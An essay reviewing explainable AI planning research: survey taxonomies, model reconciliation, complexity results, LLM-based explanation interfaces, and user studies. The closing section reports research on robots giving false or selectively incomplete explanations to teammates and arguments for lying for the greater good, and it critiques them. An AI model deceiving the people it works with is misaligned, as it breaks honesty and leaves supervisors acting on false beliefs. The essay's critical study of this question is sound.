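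The same table marks model reconciliation "n/a" for domain designers, presumably because the designer wrote the model and so has no separate mental model to correct. The "n/a" is wrong as a general rule, though it may be right for a designer who knows exactly what the model contains. A designer who forgets to enter the passages from B and D to C will believe that the robot can reach C when it can't in the model. The survey's text describes using model reconciliation to help designers who can't see why their model has no solutions.

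Similarly, the table excludes inference reconciliation for algorithm designers, but the text describes certificates of unsolvability, which the survey treats as a form of inference reconciliation, as a source of useful debugging information for them. The table is best read as a guide to which kinds of explanation each group usually needs.

### The authors' own work

The survey lists 12 papers as social explanations by model reconciliation, and 10 of them share at least one author with the survey. The other two are by one group that includes Stylianos Vasileiou, Tran Cao Son and William Yeoh. The longest list for inference reconciliation has 24 papers, and only three of them share an author with the survey.

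A figure in the preprint shows a "burst in model reconciliation approaches", but most of that burst came from one circle of collaborators, which affects how to read the survey's account of trends. This concentration is to be expected three years after the survey's authors helped introduce model reconciliation. It isn't evidence about the quality of the papers, and it would take an independent search of the literature to establish whether the survey overlooked work by others. All five papers listed as testing model reconciliation on users also share an author with the survey, so in 2020 the approach had little independent evidence behind it.

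The same 12 papers fill the "social", "contrastive" and "selective" cells for model reconciliation, so the "social" label distinguishes less than it seems to. The survey calls these explanations "inherently social" because they take account of what the user expects. A paper is therefore classified as social if it uses the method, whether or not anyone has tested how people respond.

### How later authors used the classification

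Some later authors who describe the survey's classes leave one out. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) call the survey an "excellent overview" and say that explainees could be divided more finely. In their own summary, explanations in planning concern the algorithm, the model and the reconciliation of the system's model with the user's. This summary omits plan-based explanation and treats model reconciliation, which the survey counts as a kind of model-based explanation, as a separate class.

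Čyras and colleagues also propose sorting explanations by the question they answer. Attributive explanations explain why the system reached a result, contrastive ones explain why it didn't reach a different one, and actionable ones explain how to get a better result. Under this scheme, model reconciliation and replanning with the user's constraint are both contrastive. Čyras and colleagues found no actionable explanations in planning, a gap that is hard to see when explanations are sorted by algorithm, model and plan.

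Krarup and colleagues report only two main categories from the survey, algorithm-based and model-based. The survey's table of explainees may have contributed to this, since it contains only those two classes. Omitting the separate class for describing long plans also suits their own work, because their method of replanning with the user's constraint is model-based and doesn't depend on that class.

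Saulières keeps all three classes and recommends the survey to reinforcement learning researchers, but he uses his own classification for that field, based on what a method explains and how. A method can explain a policy, a sequence of interactions with the environment or a single action. Each of these is either part of the solution π or produced by following it, so they divide up what the 2020 survey treats as one class. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences.

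His scheme also avoids one of the overlaps in the 2020 survey, which lists Koul and colleagues in two classes and Topin and Veloso in one. He puts Koul and colleagues' machine in the same cell as Topin and Veloso's simplified policies, because both use a graph to represent a policy that is hard to read.

The most substantial revision of the classification is in a 2026 overview by Baier and four colleagues, including Sreedharan. The overview covers reinforcement learning and robotics as well as planning, and it refers readers interested in planning to the 2020 survey. It divides what needs explaining into the decision sequence and the factors behind it, the algorithm, and the environment.

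These resemble the plan, the algorithm and the model, but the boundaries between them differ. In the 2020 survey, the rubble and the goal of reaching C are both part of the planning problem, so explanations that mention either are model-based. Baier and colleagues place the rubble in the environment, but treat the goal as one of the factors behind the decision sequence. They also include differences between the agent's model and the real world, such as a collapsed passage that is missing from the robot's map. The 2020 survey excluded plans that fail because of such differences.

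Baier and colleagues argue that dividing the subject into narrower fields has made it harder to share methods. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked a lot on communicating policies, while those in planning have worked less on communicating plans, even though a plan can have hundreds or thousands of steps. Model reconciliation has hardly spread from planning to reinforcement learning. Baier and colleagues call for a unified taxonomy that covers the existing work in all these fields, and hope their overview will encourage others to work towards one.

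## The problems the survey left open

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati raise some open problems in the closing remarks of *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* and others in passing. These problems include how explanations should reach the user, whether a robot should consider the explanation before it settles on a plan, how hard explanations are to compute, which explanation to give when several are equally short, and how to treat false explanations.

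### How explanations reach the user

The survey covers the content of explanations but not their delivery, and its authors expected the 2020 XAIP workshop to bring planning researchers together with people who design interfaces. The workshop later changed its name. By February 2023, when Sreedharan (2023) posted the *Call for Papers*, it had become Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (HAXP). According to ICAPS's *HAXP* (2023), it merged that year with a workshop on recognising plans, activities and intentions. The topics in ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) include adaptive user interfaces and large language models, and one of the accepted papers has the title *Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?*

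Some recent interfaces still use menus. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web page for tasks that involve both continuous change and separate steps. Users select a question and see the alternative plan. Other interfaces use a language model to improve the wording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a program produces a formal comparison of two plans. A language model then rewrites the comparison, with instructions to make it shorter and easier to understand while keeping its meaning.

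Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested whether a language model works better than a menu. Their system is for tasks where the user's goals can't all be met. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both take up the evening. An exact algorithm finds that dinner and the match conflict, and that dropping either one would fix the problem. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translates the question into one of six standard types. The algorithm works out the answer, and the language model tells the parent that they would have to cancel the match. The model also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any.

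Fouilhé and colleagues leave the planning to conventional algorithms partly because they think language models can't do it reliably. That reason may not last, since one paper they cite for it is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason is that the conflicts an exact algorithm finds are correct by construction.

In the study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 conflicts. Each goal had a point value, and participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination. The 66 who used the language model averaged 20.8 out of a possible 27, and the 65 who used the menu averaged 20.5, which is not a significant difference. But the language-model group found their interface significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

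Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). This may only be because keener participants both ask more and plan better, but that wouldn't explain why the menu group showed no such pattern.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They didn't measure whether its answers were faithful to the algorithm's results. This is a serious gap, because a correct explanation can become false when the model turns it into an answer, and a user who depends on the wording can't easily tell.

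### Planning with the explanation in mind

Most work in the survey explains a plan after the planner has found it. In their closing remarks, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot could take the need for an explanation into account while it is still planning. They point out that people make better decisions when they know they will have to explain them.

*Planning with Explanatory Actions* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) does this by treating each message to the user as an action. Moving to B changes the robot's position, while mentioning the rubble changes the user's mental model. Both kinds of action can have a cost, so an ordinary planning algorithm can weigh them against each other. A later version, *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020.

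Suppose the corridor's door is unlocked and the robot can climb over the rubble, at a total cost of 9. The supervisor still thinks the corridor costs 3. The robot can take the route through B at a cost of 6 and mention the rubble, or it can take the corridor and say nothing. If the message costs 1, explaining has the lower total cost, 7. If the radio link is so poor that the message costs 4, that total rises to 10 and the robot should climb over the rubble.

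The silent trip through the corridor is an explicable plan, which the survey excluded. That exclusion is hard to maintain here because the robot chooses a plan partly by how much explanation it would need. The robot also plans using its mental model of the supervisor's beliefs, so an error in that model may now lead to a worse route as well as a worse explanation.

Explicable plans have another drawback, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) discuss in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* The user may approve a plan for the wrong reasons, for example because the robot's real goal happens to require the same actions as the one the user has in mind. A supervisor who watches the robot use the corridor learns nothing about the rubble and might later send a person that way.

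### How hard explanations are to compute

Early attempts at this kind of planning searched through possible mental models and were too slow. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati report that newer work had shown this kind of planning to be "computationally no harder than its classical planning counterpart". Classical planning is the basic kind, in which every action has a known, certain effect.

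Two years later, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, proved that finding a minimal explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The name refers to a class of problems one level above the better-known class NP. In an NP problem, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In a Σ₂ᴾ problem, "yes" means that some choice survives every possible objection, and a computer can check any one choice against any one objection in polynomial time. For a plan π and an explanation of size k, the question is:

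Is there a set of k changes to Πᴴ after which π works and no shorter sequence of actions does?

Here Πᴴ + E is the user's mental model after the changes. The choice is the explanation, and the objections are the shorter plans. In the damaged building, mentioning the rubble meets every objection because all the shorter routes then fail. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

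Sreedharan and colleagues show that it is that hard by translating a standard logic problem into a pair of planning models. The logic problem is to decide whether some values of the variables X make a formula true for all values of the variables Y. In the translation, each explanation of the right size fixes the values of X, and each plan shorter than the original corresponds to values of Y that make the formula false. The original plan is optimal exactly when no such values of Y exist, so a fast method for finding explanations would also solve the logic problem quickly.

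The proof assumes that the robot knows the user's mental model, that both use the same facts and action names, and that every action costs 1. The building fits this if a passage with a cost of 4 is split into four steps of cost 1. The robot's plan is part of the input and is already optimal in the robot's model. The difficulty comes from keeping the explanation short, since listing every difference between the two models always works and is easy to compute.

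This result and the survey's claim are about different problems:

| Problem | What the program has to find | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | A plan that reaches the goal | PSPACE-complete |
| Expectation-aware planning | A plan and changes to the mental model, such that the plan works in both models | PSPACE-complete |
| Minimal explanation | k changes that make a given plan optimal in the mental model | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
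| Classical planning with a limit as long as a given plan | A plan within the limit | NP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains Σ₂ᴾ, which contains NP. The survey's claim is correct because expectation-aware planning is in the same class as classical planning. The 2022 result doesn't contradict that claim. If the classes are distinct, as researchers generally assume, finding a minimal explanation is easier than classical planning in the worst case.

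But Sreedharan and colleagues say this comparison isn't quite fair. An explainer already has the plan and only needs to rule out shorter ones. Ordinary planning with a comparable limit on length is NP-complete, and explanation is harder than that. They also note that the expectation-aware result requires the plan to work in both models but leaves out the difficulty of proving it optimal, which was central to the original definition. Classical planning can also be very hard, so a problem that is no harder may still be difficult to solve.

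Most programs for finding minimal explanations still use blind search, trying each change alone, then every pair, and so on. In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) instead translate the task into problems that existing planners can solve.

In Stackelberg planning, a leader acts first and a follower responds. Here, the leader chooses the changes to the mental model and carries out the robot's plan. The follower tries to show that the plan fails or that a shorter one exists, and if it can't, the changes are a valid explanation. FOND (fully observable non-deterministic) planning has actions with several possible outcomes, and the version used here requires a policy that succeeds whatever the outcome. The outcomes represent all the shorter sequences of actions the explanation must rule out.

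Sreedharan and Bercher compared both translations with blind search and an older logic-based method. They used 100 problems, 25 from each of four standard planning tasks, with a 30-minute limit per problem.

| Method | Block stacking | Deliveries | Rovers | Air travel | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg planning | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Blind search | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
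| Logic-based method | 25 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| FOND planning | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 18 |

The Stackelberg translation is clearly the better of the two new methods, but it did not clearly beat blind search. The 100 problems came from 20 original ones, and the Stackelberg planner and blind search were each faster on average on 10 of those. On the largest air-travel problem, the Stackelberg planner took 328 seconds and blind search took 50. Sreedharan and Bercher think that blind search did well because the explanations were short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 changes.

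The test also favoured blind search because the researchers created each mental model by making only five random changes to the initial state, so there were at most 2⁵ = 32 possible explanations to try. With 20 differences there would be over a million. The Stackelberg planner was faster on all the block-stacking problems, which had the longest explanations, so it may well do better when the models differ more, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

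### Choosing between equally small explanations

All of these methods look for an explanation of a certain size, but size doesn't determine whether the robot should mention the rubble or the locked door. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) reports that users place different values on explanations that the theory treats as equivalent. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati cite this finding and call for more research on how to choose between such explanations.

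One remedy would be to give each fact a weight and look for the explanation with the lowest total weight, as the work on excuses does with costs. Finding the weights is the difficult part. A supervisor with a clearing crew may care most about the rubble, while one with keys may want to know about the lock. The weights would have to depend on what the supervisor can do next as well as on what they believe.

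Later researchers have focused more on finding minimal explanations than on choosing among them. Sreedharan and Bercher's methods accept any explanation of the required size. In the system by Fouilhé and colleagues, the language model selects which conflicts to mention by following examples in its instructions, but the researchers didn't test whether it selects well. There is therefore still no practical rule for applying Zahedi and colleagues' finding.

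Preferences also raise an ethical problem. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether it is acceptable for a robot to give the explanation a user prefers if another would be more valid.

### False explanations

The survey's authors note that model reconciliation can produce false explanations if the changes no longer have to agree with the robot's own model, and that this raises questions about the ethics of modelling people's beliefs. Two of them had already asked people what they thought, in a study that Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) describe in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*

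The participants were 147 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. For 49 of them, both members were human. Another 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate, and for the other 48 the teammate on the receiving end was a robot. They rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered four kinds of behaviour:

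- telling a teammate that an unsearched area is clear, so that the teammate goes elsewhere and the search is more efficient
- explaining a roundabout route by saying, falsely, that one door is blocked, because the true explanation involves several piles of rubble
- explaining the route with a true summary that played no part in choosing it
- blocking a teammate's path so that they have to unlock a door the other member needs, which makes their own route longer

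For all but the summary, participants also said whether the behaviour would still be fine if the teammate was likely to find out.

Opinion on the false report about the searched area split into two camps, and the groups differed little. People were more willing to accept the false explanation about the door, and about 60% approved when the teammate was a robot. Approval disappeared if the teammate was likely to find out, unless that teammate was a robot. The true summary was much more popular, and only 15% objected to it even between humans, where support was weakest. Blocking the path divided people when both teammates were human, but about 60% approved of doing it to a robot.

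Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public is positive about lying for the greater good, especially if the other person won't find out. This goes further than their results, since they report that the answers formed two opposing groups with no consensus. The statements also mentioned the benefit of the behaviour ("since it achieves greater teaming performance"), which may have encouraged people to agree. The statement about the blocked path refers to "untrue information", although nobody in that scenario says anything. The participants were judging a story, so the study can't show how people react when a real robot has misled them.

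The argument for letting robots give false explanations is that they might save lives. In a rescue, the radio link may be poor and time may be short, so a robot could use one false sentence in place of several true ones. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where doctors once hid bad news to avoid discouraging patients, and where placebos can relieve symptoms. A robot with better sensors or more computing power might similarly know what is best for the team.

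The argument for lying only works if the robot can predict the consequences of the lie, which is hard to do in a collapsed building. The supervisor will go on using the map after the conversation ends, and a false report of a blocked door could keep rescuers out of a room they should search. Lying could also damage trust. A placebo stops working once patients learn that doctors deceive them, and people who work with a robot for months have many chances to find out that it lies. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that support for deception has fallen among both doctors and patients. Patients also accept an unequal relationship with their doctors because they expect to recover and regain their independence, and working with a machine generally offers nothing comparable.

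True explanations can also mislead. A minimal explanation deliberately leaves some of the user's mistakes uncorrected. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book whose authors include Sreedharan and Kambhampati, acknowledges that one could call this a lie by omission, since the user's false beliefs may be the only reason the explanation can be so short. The book reserves the word "lie" for statements the robot knows to be false. That distinction is reasonable, but it may matter little to a supervisor who acts on an incomplete map. A robot could reduce the harm by saying that its explanation is incomplete and offering the remaining differences on request.

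Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that model reconciliation doesn't produce outright false explanations unless someone programs it to. They conclude in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that designers should avoid such explanations unless users consent in advance and the designers can show real long-term benefits. That consent is hard to obtain. In the English case of Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon was held liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis, even though the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. A user who agrees to unspecified deception knows even less about what they are accepting than that patient did.
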